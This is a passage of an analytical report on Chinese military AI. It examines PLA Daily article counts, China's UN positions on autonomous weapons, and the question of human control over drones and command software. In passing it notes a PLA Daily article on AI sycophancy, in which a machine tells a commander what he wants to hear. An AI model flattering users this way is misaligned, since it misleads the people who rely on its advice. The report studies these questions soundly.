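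By this measure, 45 articles asserted the commander's final authority in 2018 and 153 did so in 2025, 3.4 times as many. Lim uses the increase in a larger argument about Xi's purges of the high command. He writes that the newspaper repeats the PLA's message "with increasing frequency".

However, the number of *PLA Daily* articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose over the same period, from 967 to 2,513. The 45 articles in 2018 were about 4.7% of that total, and the 153 in 2025 were about 6.1%. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would still have been about 117 such articles in 2025, so the growth in AI coverage alone would account for about two-thirds of the increase.

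The remaining rise is small enough that it could be due to chance. If an article about AI had the same chance of asserting the commander's authority in both years, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. A better comparison would use only articles that link AI to command, since a story about a drone delivering food is unlikely to mention a commander's authority. Lim reports that the number of these articles "roughly tripled", while the assertions rose 3.4-fold, so there was almost no change in emphasis.

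The raw count still matters for judging how often the PLA put the message in front of its officers. A regular reader of *PLA Daily* would have seen it less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025. The share is a better measure of whether the newspaper came to stress human authority more strongly when it discussed AI. The published figures suggest it did so only slightly, if at all. Lim's more modest point, that enthusiasm for AI did not crowd out the message, holds up well on either measure.

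Most of the 57,000 articles must concern command or Party control alone, not AI. Even if *PLA Daily* had covered AI at its 2025 rate for the whole eight and a half years, it would have printed only about 21,000 articles on the subject. The newspaper's count of editorials and theoretical articles doesn't work as a denominator either. It reported publishing more than 2,600 of these in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), but Lim searched news stories as well, so some of his 153 articles may fall outside that total.

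Lim's count isn't enough to support his claim that *PLA Daily* "consistently" takes the commander's side whenever it addresses who has authority. The newspaper published Li Minghai's "out of the loop" prediction in January 2019, and Takagi found authors there in 2023 who expected AI to dominate decisions in battle. Such articles may well be rare, but Lim gives no count of them to compare with the 153, and a search for one view can't show how often authors expressed the opposite one.

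### What keywords miss

A keyword search finds words but doesn't show what the author meant by them. The simplest difficulty is negation. A search for "the commander decides" would match the hypothetical sentence "It is no longer realistic to insist that the commander decides every strike," even though its author is arguing against that requirement.

Quotation causes similar errors. In the Lancaster study, 90 of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. A Chinese officer who summarizes the Pentagon's rules may well use "human-in-the-loop" without taking a position on what the PLA should do. PLA engineers also use the phrase to describe simulators. Lim's rule requires an explicit statement about the final decision, which should exclude some of these cases, but outsiders can't tell how many without the full list of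 search terms.

Searches also miss relevant articles. A contributor to *PLA Daily* wrote in June 2025 that new equipment is like a violin, which matters less than the skill of the person playing it. A search for stock phrases would probably miss this comparison, though human readers might also disagree about whether it implies that humans have final authority.

Reprints are a minor problem for Lim because all his articles come from one newspaper, but they would badly distort a search of the Chinese internet. Wang and colleagues note that Xinhua and the *Guangming Daily* website republished many of the *PLA Daily* articles they collected, so one essay could easily be counted three times.

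The most serious gap is between command decisions and weapon release. "The commander decides" may mean that the commander chooses among plans drafted by software, hours before anything fires. In one *PLA Daily* article that Wang and colleagues translate, two authors from an air defense brigade describe a system that would assign strikes to different weapons and autonomously complete the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. They call it a decision-support system. If they had added a sentence about the commander's final responsibility, their article would have met Lim's test. Lim himself notes that the newspaper describes commanders delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. So some of the 153 articles could be by authors who would accept a weapon that fires without anyone's approval.

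Errors like these could cancel out over time, but they could also grow as writers adopt new phrases. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the articles Lim counted from 2018 and 20% of those from 2025 did not assert the commander's authority. The corrected shares would be about 4.4% and 4.9%, and most of the rise would disappear. Lim has not published an error rate, though he offers the article-level counts on request. The two years together contain only 198 of these articles, so one person who reads Chinese could check them all in about a week.

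### What a sound sample should report

Nobody can read everything the PLA publishes, and a small study can be perfectly good if readers can see how its authors chose and counted. For human control, a study should report at least the following:

1. The publications, dates and search terms, and how many texts dropped out at each step. Bresnick does this well.
2. Whether it counts articles, authors or individual claims, and how it handles reprints and repeat contributors.
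3. Separate results for choosing a plan, selecting a target, firing and calling off an attack. Many authors will cover only one of these, and "not discussed" should be its own category.
4. Whether the author is describing the PLA, a foreign military or war in general.
5. The number of articles on each side, including views that the researcher finds marginal.
6. An error rate. Two people can code the same random batch separately and report how often they agree. For a keyword count, they should check some of the articles that the search rejected as well as those it found.
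7. Who wrote the articles and in what format, so that an editorial does not count the same as a cadet's essay.
8. A complete list of the texts.

None of the seven studies meets all of these conditions, and meeting the third would change the results most. A researcher who applied it to Lim's 153 articles might find that 140 concern plans and only a handful concern firing. This is a guess, but it's easy to test, and the result would be more useful than collecting another hundred thousand articles.

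### Why a majority is still not a policy

Even a perfect count would measure published opinion, and the PLA does not base its rules on how many articles support a view. One regulation from the CMC would outweigh everything in Lim's corpus. If 90 of 100 officers who write about drones wanted a person to approve every strike, but the other ten worked in the office that drafts the drone regulations, those ten would be a much better guide to what the regulations will require.

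People also write more about what is missing or in dispute than about what everyone already does. Bresnick treated his authors' recommendations as signs of what they thought the PLA lacked. By the same logic, a run of articles urging commanders to keep control of AI might mean that the PLA has a firm rule and is teaching it, or equally that some officers have begun to leave too much to the software.

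Counts are better at showing change, as long as the newspaper, the search rules and the denominator stay the same. If the share of *PLA Daily* articles that explicitly require a person to approve each attack rose from almost nothing to a third within a year, something would probably have happened inside the PLA. An analyst would then know when to look for a new regulation, but not what it contained.

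## How do official statements on human control compare with what officers write?

Since 2018 the Chinese government has set out its position on autonomous weapons, mostly at the United Nations. These statements commit China far more than an officer's signed article does, but they resolve few of the questions the officers' essays leave open. China has called for "human control" without specifying how much, and the ban it has described would cover almost no weapon that exists or that anyone is likely to build.

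### The ban China proposed in 2018

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members meet in Geneva in a group of government experts, which works by consensus, so a single country can hold up an agreement.

On April 13, 2018, China's delegation told the group that it wanted to negotiate a ban on "the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use. A country could therefore still design, build and store the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would have allowed the contest, so the two announcements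 were compatible.

China had submitted a position paper a few days earlier. Lawfare, which carried the same article, pointed out that this paper did not endorse a ban at all. It did contain a definition, which *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a web post, quotes from an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*. A lethal autonomous weapon has five essential features:

1. It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
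2. No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. It learns from its environment and expands its own abilities.

The list covers very different weapons depending on whether a weapon needs only one of the five characteristics or all of them. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) removes most of the doubt by proposing to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics". But it also says these characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, so a weapon that met them all might still be allowed if China added a sixth.

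This leaves out a lot, including the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars after launch. It would also leave out a hypothetical drone that waits in an unattended box near a border. When its sensors detect people, the drone takes off, picks out those carrying weapons and kills them. The drone improves its tactics after every attack. An officer at headquarters can send a signal to stop it but never has to approve anything.

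| Feature | Harpy | Invented border drone |
|---|---|---|
| Can kill | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | Arguable, since a crew chooses the area and launches it | Yes, unless the stop signal counts as control |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes, if the crew cannot recall it | No |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it looks for radars | No, it looks for armed people |
| Learns and expands its abilities | No | Yes |
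| Covered by the ban | No | No |

The border drone fails two of the five tests for a banned weapon, though many people would call it a killer robot. Even without the stop signal, it would fall outside the ban because it would still choose among targets. An old landmine comes closer to meeting all five tests. It kills whoever steps on it, nobody controls it, and the army that laid it usually can't switch it off, but it doesn't learn.

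The fourth and fifth features also rarely go together. A machine advanced enough to learn in combat could normally tell a tank from a bus, and an army would have little use for one that attacked both alike. International humanitarian law already prohibits attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the ban would add little even if such a machine appeared.

There is a case for starting with a narrow ban. China cited the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model, and that protocol prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Agreement was possible partly because armies had to give up so little and could keep their laser rangefinders. But engineers already knew how to build a blinding laser, whereas no army is known to want a weapon with all five of China's features.

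### A misleading quotation from the House of Lords

In September 2023 Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, testified to the British House of Lords' AI in Weapons Systems Committee. Asked whether people in China were debating the ethics of AI weapons, Zeng replied that Chinese delegations had repeatedly urged other countries to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and contrasted this with the positions of Russia and the United States (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2023). A journalist could quote that part of the reply accurately and still mislead readers about what China wants to prohibit.

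Zeng addressed the definition later in the same answer, saying that Chinese definitions tend to be narrower than British or American ones. When Lord Grocott asked about this, Zeng listed the five features and concluded, "so far, no such weapon exists, so what are we going to ban?" He added that Chinese diplomats consider the definition necessary and do not think it narrow. Quoting only the first answer misrepresents his testimony as a claim that China wants to outlaw weapons that choose their own targets.

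Zeng also told the committee that the PLA's 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI "to automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". The definition does not require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn, and the invented border drone easily fits it. The PLA's ordinary term thus covered the weapons that worry most foreigners, while China's diplomats offered to ban something much rarer. The definitions differ in purpose, since one helps officers understand each other and the other sets the limits of a possible treaty. But "AI weapon" in a PLA article does not necessarily mean the kind of system China has proposed to prohibit.

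### What "human control" meant in 2022

The 2022 working paper is the most informative official text on the human role because it describes the weapons China would keep. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have all five features, and "acceptable" ones, which "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control".

China said that people must be able to use such a weapon reliably and suspend it "at any time", and that the weapon must comply with the laws of war. China did not require anyone to approve an attack, so a human on the loop is enough. A warship's missile defenses in automatic mode would therefore qualify. The hypothetical border drone might qualify too, if the stop signal worked and the drone could reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

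Some weapons fit neither category. A Harpy that its crew cannot recall falls outside the "unacceptable" category because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn, and outside the "acceptable" one because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that diplomats argue about have only some of the five features, and China did not explain what should happen to those that fit neither category.

"At any time" is potentially the strictest phrase in the paper. Taken literally, it rules out any drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link, because nobody could suspend it then. But operating without a link is one of the main military reasons for autonomy. China wrote in the same paper that autonomy makes a weapon less dependent on "human and external resources" and helps it survive on the battlefield, and PLA officers make much the same argument. China doesn't reconcile the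 two points in the paper, and a future Chinese negotiator could read "at any time" as "whenever the link is working".

The paper also leaves enforcement to each government. Countries would choose measures according to their "own national situation", train their personnel and ensure "necessary" interaction between people and machines. China warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defenses. It also suggested that experts distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people. These distinctions are sensible, but each could become another exemption.

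### From the Lima understanding to Jiang Bin

Later statements repeat the promise of human control in fewer words. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that "relevant weapon systems should remain under human control", but it did not define "relevant".

The most specific commitment came a month later, in November 2024, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima and the two affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Because it covers a particular decision and Xi gave it personally, this understanding outranks every other text in this section on that subject. But it doesn't mention drones or other conventional weapons. A president who decided on a nuclear launch because faulty software reported an attack would also be complying with it, since a person would have made the decision. The understanding is political and has no inspections or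 penalties.

On March 11, 2026, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made the broadest statement. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he called for people to keep all relevant weapon systems under their control to prevent "technological runaway" and criticized "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". That phrase seems to go further than the 2022 paper, because an algorithm has a good deal of power over life and death if the border drone decides whom to kill and an officer can only stop it.

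But Jiang was answering a reporter's question about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that the American military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. His list of dangerous choices follows the question closely: unrestricted military use, violating other countries' sovereignty, and letting AI "excessively" affect decisions about war. The list is mainly a criticism of Washington. It is reasonable to hold China to the principle Jiang stated, but there is no sign that he was announcing a new rule for PLA operators.

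The change from "should remain" in 2024 to "must be" in 2026 is also weak evidence of a change in position, because both are English versions and the same Chinese verb can be translated either way.

### What China does when states vote

China's voting record at the United Nations is only slightly easier to interpret than the wording of its official statements. It abstained on resolutions about autonomous weapons three years in a row.

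The 2023 resolution mostly asked governments for their views and the Secretary-General for a report. The United Nations recorded a committee vote of 164 to 5, with China among eight abstentions. In December 2024 China abstained again, along with 14 other countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine among those 14. These countries are unlikely to have all abstained for the same reasons.

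In 2025 the resolution called on the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it too modest because it neither started treaty negotiations nor required more consultations. Even so, China abstained. The final vote in December was 164 to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the United States and Russia were among the six.

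China may have abstained because it wants to keep the subject within the convention, which it calls the most appropriate forum. That would explain its abstention in 2024, when the resolution led to separate consultations the following May. It explains the 2025 abstention less well, because that resolution supported the convention's own work. A better explanation may be that China thinks it is too early to negotiate. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and that countries should first agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what to regulate. Since the experts work by consensus, a dispute about the definition could prevent those conditions from being met for years.

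An abstention, or even a vote against a resolution, is weak evidence of a state's position on the principle involved, as a vote on a related subject shows. In the same December session, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems. The United States, Britain and France voted against, 13 months after Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear use. The American administration had changed by then, and the resolution covered much more than the launch decision, so the vote does not prove that Washington rejected human control over that decision. China was not among the nine opponents, but this does not show whether it supported the text, abstained or missed the vote.

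China probably voted for a third resolution, which arranged informal talks on military AI. The United Nations named every country that opposed it or abstained, and China was not among them. China seems more comfortable with talks than with texts that point toward a treaty, and it has also been cautious about voluntary pledges. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation promoted "human-centered" military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, but China did not join the declaration.

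The convention's experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on September 5, 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted it. China was presumably one of them, or at least did not block the text. If the agreed definition leaves out the requirement that nobody can stop the weapon, China has moved a long way from its 2018 paper, and comparing the two texts would be more useful than studying speeches about responsible AI.

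Countries at the convention's review conference in November 2026 agreed to continue talking but left open whether future measures would be binding. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Singapore broadcaster CNA (unrelated to the American research organization of that name) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". It is unclear from that wording whether China was among them. The outcome does suit China's position of October 2025, when it supported a treaty but was in no hurry to start writing one.

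### Xi's call for more military AI

In July 2026, four months after Jiang's statement, Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI at a Politburo study session, according to the Ukrainian account that also covered General Zhu's article. If the two statements conflicted, Xi's would prevail, because he can give the PLA orders, while Jiang can only describe its position to reporters.

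They don't formally conflict. China said in 2022 that acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, so the PLA could field many more of them and still respect that position. The English word "autonomous" may also exaggerate what Xi asked for. If he used *wuren*, he was calling for more uncrewed equipment, which might include remotely piloted drones. An argument that depends on his exact words would need the official Chinese summary.

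Xi's remarks may loosen human control in practice, even though they don't authorize anyone to do so. An engineer might have to choose between a drone that returns to base when it loses contact and one that continues the attack. Xi's call gives the engineer a reason to choose the second, because the enemy will be jamming in a real war. Jiang's statement is too general to require the safer design. Organizations usually respond more to an instruction to do more of something than to a principle with no test for compliance. This is speculation about incentives, and a strict internal rule could prevent this effect.

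### Chang Ching's warning, and a reply

Most official statements are written for foreigners. Chang Ching, a researcher at the Society for Strategic Studies in Taiwan, made the strongest argument against relying on such texts in a 2015 post about China's new white paper on military strategy. The State Council's information office published the paper, and the same office handles the Party's propaganda abroad under another name. No law required the white paper, and nothing in it bound the PLA. Chang wrote that officers rarely cite these papers as guidance for operations or doctrine, and that they mostly describe past achievements. Several senior colonels presented the Chinese paper to the press, whereas the US defense secretary and the top US general presented the American strategy of the same year.

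The warning also applies to China's white paper on arms control, which the information office issued in November 2025, and to some diplomatic papers. In a report to members of the weapons convention, China (2025) described its approach to military AI as "responsible and constructive", right after saying its peacekeepers had cleared tens of thousands of landmines. Both claims may be true, but the passage is a record of good behavior and contains no instructions for drone operators.

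Chang goes too far in some respects. AMS researchers help draft the defense white papers, and foreign analysts learned from the 2015 paper that China had revised its military strategic guidelines. A white paper can therefore reveal a decision even though it isn't the order that carries it out. Chang also acknowledges that PLA members learn the white paper's positions in their political education, so a text written for foreigners also reaches Chinese soldiers. It would be awkward for the PLA to teach them a principle and then order them to ignore it in the field.

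The main reply to Chang is that breaking a public commitment harms a government, no matter who drafted the words. China has told other countries for years that people must control weapons, and has criticized the United States for giving algorithms too much power. If a Chinese drone killed civilians without anyone's approval, other governments would quote Jiang's words to Beijing. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first shows that such commitments can also influence debate inside the PLA. The AMS strategists who wrote that China "can" launch on warning also argued that this was consistent with the promise.

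The same example shows the limit of this reply. The strategists kept the promise by interpreting it in a way that allowed the option they were discussing, and "human control" is much easier to reinterpret than "never first". A breach would also be harder to detect. Everyone would know that China had used a nuclear weapon, but wreckage from a drone may not reveal whether an operator approved the strike, watched it happen or had lost contact an hour earlier. Breaking a vague promise in secret has few consequences. The next section takes up the separate question of whether Chinese leaders mean what they say about human command.

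### When a statement and an essay disagree

Officers' essays have less authority than government statements, but they are often more specific. An officer may explain who would choose the target and what the machine would do next, while a diplomat promises more generally that people will control weapons. Most apparent disagreements between them arise because they are describing different things.

Two writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey sound bolder than Jiang because they would leave the strike itself to AI-enabled weapons. But their proposal would be consistent with the 2022 paper as long as someone could suspend the weapons, so it does not show that officers reject official policy.

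Some officers are stricter than their government. Another author in that survey wanted commanders to issue every combat order personally, which the government's 2022 paper does not require. People who assume that diplomats are more cautious than soldiers will misread such an article, perhaps as proof that the PLA has adopted a stricter rule than any China has offered in Geneva. Zeng told the Lords that the PLA is divided between people who give priority to human control and others who want to remove humans to gain an advantage over the United States.

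Official statements and officers' writings sometimes really do disagree. *PLA Daily* printed Li Minghai's "out of the loop" prediction nine months after China's delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The delegation's statement is much better evidence of what China had proposed to other governments, but Li's article is better evidence of whether PLA writers could still debate the subject. They apparently could, since the newspaper's editors would hardly have printed a direct challenge to settled Party policy. Neither text, nor a compromise between the two, shows what the PLA's regulations required in 2019.

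An official text also deserves more weight when it is more precise. Xi has personally committed to having humans decide when to launch nuclear missiles, so an officer's article arguing that AI should decide would count for little. An officer's proposal to let a drone attack after losing contact would deserve more attention, because no leader has publicly ruled that out and the only official text that seems to do so is a working paper from 2022.

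That proposal would at least give outsiders something to check. A drone that nobody can suspend while the enemy is jamming it does not meet China's own description of an acceptable weapon, which humans must be able to suspend "at any time". If the PLA bought or trained with such a drone, foreign diplomats could ask Beijing whether that phrase still meant what it appeared to mean in 2022.

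## Can the PLA's insistence on human command be taken at face value?

Writers in *PLA Daily* have insisted for years that human commanders must make the final decisions. The reason given in a 2025 article that Lim cites is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. The repetition shows that the PLA approves of the message, but not why. The motive matters because it affects when the PLA would abandon the principle. A government that only wants to reassure foreigners, for example, could abandon it on the first day of a war.

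### Five reasons to keep saying it

| Possible reason | What else outsiders should see if it is true | What could make the PLA drop the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Officers believe that a person must answer for killing | Crews practice overruling the software, and officers object to particular weapons | Defeats that officers blame on slow human approval |
| Marx and Mao taught that people decide wars | Older articles use the same phrases about computers or missiles, and new ones have little detail about AI | Very little, because the tenet fits almost any weapon |
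| The Party wants to control the use of force | The most dangerous weapons have the tightest rules, and only senior, politically trusted people may approve their use | Leaders coming to trust software more than officers |
| Officers are defending their own position | Commanders make the argument more often than engineers do, and mostly about headquarters | Officers losing influence over what editors print |
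| The PLA wants to reassure foreigners | The message is more common in English and around United Nations meetings than in texts for soldiers | War, or a decision that frightening people is more useful |

Lim finds the newspaper's arguments "strikingly professional rather than political", which favors the first reason. Some of the articles are also too detailed to be slogans. One warned that a model might direct fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. But an engineer could raise that concern just to avoid wasting missiles, without having any view on who should be held responsible for a death.

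Specialists disagree about how far the PLA is a professional fighting force. Heath (2025) argued in *The Chinese Military’s Doubtful Combat Readiness* that it remains focused on upholding Party rule rather than preparing for war. Tirk (2026) argued the opposite in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. Neither view settles the question of human control, because an army focused on Party rule can still include officers with firm principles about killing, and an army that seriously expects to fight has a stronger reason to let machines fire when people are too slow.

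The second reason goes back to Mao, who wrote in *On Protracted War* in 1938 that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". A 2018 article in Lim's collection seems to echo him when it calls the human the "leading factor" in war. Mao's tenet is about whole wars, in which morale and popular support matter, so it puts almost no limit on a particular weapon. Even a drone that picks its own targets fits the tenet, because people design, buy and launch it. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, an article from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, summarizes a more modern argument by the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui, who holds that winning takes initiative, thought and creativity, which humans have in an advanced degree. This argument could stop holding as machines improve, because it depends on what they lack.

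The Party has its own reasons to want a person in charge. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) says that PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and that Party leaders value this arrangement because it reinforces their control. The Party can also control an officer through promotion, discipline or imprisonment, which would not work on a program.

However, distrust of people can also be a reason to rely on machines. Nouwens thinks that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. The desire for Party control could therefore lead to more human control or less, depending on whether the humans in question are the leaders or their officers.

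Officers who write that experienced commanders are irreplaceable may also be protecting their own careers. More than 100 senior officers have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. If the purges were the main reason for this claim, the share of articles about AI that make it should have risen sharply after 2022, but that share barely rose between 2018 and 2025. Officers could still have been defending their jobs against AI throughout the period.

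A desire to reassure foreigners explains China's diplomacy better than it explains the newspaper's articles. At the A Coruña summit, China praised human-centered AI but stayed out of the declaration, which would suit a government that wanted credit for restraint without new obligations. But publishing about three articles a week in a Chinese-language newspaper for soldiers would be an inefficient way to reach foreign governments. Comparing the PLA's English and Chinese articles on the same subject would be a good test of this explanation, though no published study seems to have made the comparison.

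Several of these reasons could apply at once. A lecturer might write from conviction, an editor might like that the article echoes Mao, and the CMC might approve because it wants someone to blame. "Responsibility" in the article could refer to the officer's conscience, the Party's disciplinary system or both.

### The dispute over weak officers

In 2026 American and Japan-based researchers disagreed in print about whether China's leaders want to rely on commanders. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *China's AI Arsenal*, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests and found that the PLA was urgently experimenting with AI, including software that helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. They think China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. The PLA therefore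 "may be tempted" to use such software as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They fear that commanders who rely too much on computer analysis will misread an opponent's signals and make unsound decisions.

Lim replied in August that *PLA Daily* gives this idea almost no support. Its writers have AI process information and generate options, and leave the decision to the commander. He called their insistence evidence of "institutional commitment" but said it did not show whether they were sincere. He argued that if AI is taking over from weak commanders, the leadership is imposing the change on an institution that has publicly taken the opposite position.

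The procurement requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but poor evidence of why. A unit that asks for planning software is unlikely to explain in a public notice that its officers are incompetent. American forces buy similar software despite having far more combat experience. The longer CSET study behind the essay cites Bresnick's own earlier essay, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), for the point about distrust of officers, rather than any of the requests. The study's summary states as fact that the PLA views these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but the takeaways section says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in using them for this.

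Other evidence supports the idea. PLA writers have criticized the force's commanders for years with slogans such as the "five incapables" (五个不会), which include being unable to judge a situation or make an operational decision. Wang and colleagues thought it worth watching whether the PLA would use advanced AI to make up for shortcomings it sees in its commanders. The Takshashila Institution says that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience, but its main example, an article about using ChatGPT for data analysis and decision support, is weak evidence for that claim. Bresnick, however, wrote in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may inhibit its use of such software. Leaders could still want the software even if their organization is bad at using it.

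Lim's newspaper evidence doesn't contradict the *Foreign Affairs* essay as much as he suggests. Suppose software ranks three plans for a brigade commander who has never fought and gives the first a 90 percent chance of success. The commander approves it but can't judge whether the estimate is reliable. A *PLA Daily* writer could accurately say that the commander made the final decision, and Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul could just as accurately say that AI had made up for a weak officer. The articles Lim counted rule out an open endorsement of replacing the commander's authority, but not heavy dependence on the machine's advice. Wang and colleagues found PLA authors worrying that military decision-makers lack AI literacy, which would make such dependence harder to avoid.

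"Institutional commitment" is also a strong term for what appears in the newspaper. A commitment normally makes it hard to change course. Most of these articles are signed, and the editors have also published writers who expected machines to take over. The CMC could easily stop printing articles that insist on human command and print more of those that expect machines to take over.

It is also unclear who would be imposing the change on whom. The newspaper belongs to a commission that Xi chairs, so it would be odd for it to carry years of institutional resistance to his plans. A simpler explanation is that the leadership sees no conflict between buying a great deal of decision software and saying that commanders remain responsible. Lim also claims that the military's "own discourse" rejects substitution, which is too broad a claim to rest on a single newspaper. According to InternetUA, Major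 General Zhu called for AI to automate decisions in real time in an article in the PLA's leading journal, published the same month as Lim's essay.

### Twenty to one

Lim supports the professional reading with a count. When *PLA Daily* writers defend human command, their references to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those to Party leadership by "well over 20 to one". At face value, this suggests that officers insist on human command because they care about winning battles and bearing responsibility, and that Party control has little to do with it.

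He warns against taking the PLA's insistence on human command at face value. In the PLA, professional duty and Party control are not separate, so an argument in operational language can serve a political purpose. The count measures only the writers' language, and their motives could be quite different from what that language suggests.

The ratio also needs a baseline. An article about who should make decisions in battle will almost inevitably mention commanders and battlefields. If articles about artillery or fuel supply also favored operational language by 20 to one, the figure would reflect how PLA officers write about any military subject. The figure would be more informative if the ratio in those articles were five to one.

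Writers may also leave the Party out because nobody disputes its authority. An American officer who argues that a captain should approve a strike doesn't usually add that the president is commander in chief. So the ratio could be high even if Party control is the PLA's main reason for keeping people in charge.

### What silence can show

Lim's most original finding is about something he could not find. He describes a way in which Xi's purges could damage military AI:

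1. An officer sees superiors disappear and becomes afraid to report bad news.
2. The officer exaggerates the unit's readiness.
3. The false report enters the data that decision software uses.
4. The software gives a commander confident advice based on it.

The problem would mostly affect software that depends on human reports, such as a program that estimates which brigades are ready to fight. A system that identifies submarines from sonar recordings would be much less affected.

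Each part of this chain is plausible. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certifications and fabricated maintenance books among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA. The CMC's disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* also covers the topics separately. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of data, and the yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The phrase for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet none of the roughly 57,000 articles he searched linked fear of the purges to false reports and then to bad data for AI.

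PLA officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may have noticed it but be unable to write in the CMC's newspaper that its chairman's campaign teaches officers to lie. Lim accepts that open sources cannot show which is true, and he bases his argument on the second possibility.

The June 2026 article on AI sycophancy makes the second possibility somewhat more likely. Editors who understand that a machine can give a commander the answers he wants can probably also imagine a frightened colonel doing the same, but it is safer for them to criticize the machine.

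The army can address a problem it cannot discuss in print, contrary to Lim's conclusion. Officers can raise it in classified reports or closed meetings, and inspectors can check units without publishing an explanation of why people lie. The CMC was already trying to stop false reporting through its disciplinary rules. But the silence in print means that outsiders can't follow any such work, and officers who depend on the open press can't learn from it.

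Silence is good evidence that something doesn't exist only if the writers would know about it, have a reason to mention it and be free to do so, and if a search would find what they wrote. If the link Lim couldn't find does exist, the writers may know about it and have a reason to mention it, and he tried several search terms, but they clearly wouldn't be free to publish it.

The same rule applies to machines that fire without approval. If an analyst finds no Chinese text saying that PLA drones may attack on their own when communications fail, that is almost no evidence that the PLA forbids it. Most essayists wouldn't know the rules for a particular drone, and an officer who did know them would probably not be free to publish them. An admission would also embarrass a government that calls for human control abroad.

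The absence of a published rule is also not evidence that the PLA secretly allows weapons to fire without human approval. If no article says that an operator must approve every shot from a certain drone, the PLA may have no such rule, or it may have one in a classified manual.

Some published statements bear on whether the PLA would keep humans in command, but they don't settle it. Wang and colleagues report that Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District described intelligent combat systems that make "instant kills" possible. An instant kill leaves little time for human approval, but Zeng could have meant that software speeds up every step except the human decision, or that a commander gives permission before the target appears.

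### Procurement requests

Purchasing records avoid one weakness of essays, because a unit that publishes a request presumably wants companies to supply something. CSET's "Wish List" is the most detailed study of these records so far. It started with more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese originals and concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

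The PLA's requests covered AI in every domain of warfare. It wanted software to predict social unrest, recognize ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, and produce or detect fake videos. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes.

The American armed forces divide targeting into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon and when to use it, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests that CSET found were about finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were about assessing damage. Hardly any were about choosing when to fire or carrying out the attack, the steps that matter most for human control.

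CSET also describes a request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If one person ran such a system and had to approve attacks by 80 drones within the same minute, they would have less than a second for each. In practice, a commander would have to approve attacks in groups or let the drones attack without approval. But the description doesn't specify how many people would run the system, whether the aircraft would be armed or what "control" would include.

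The study has important limits for this question:

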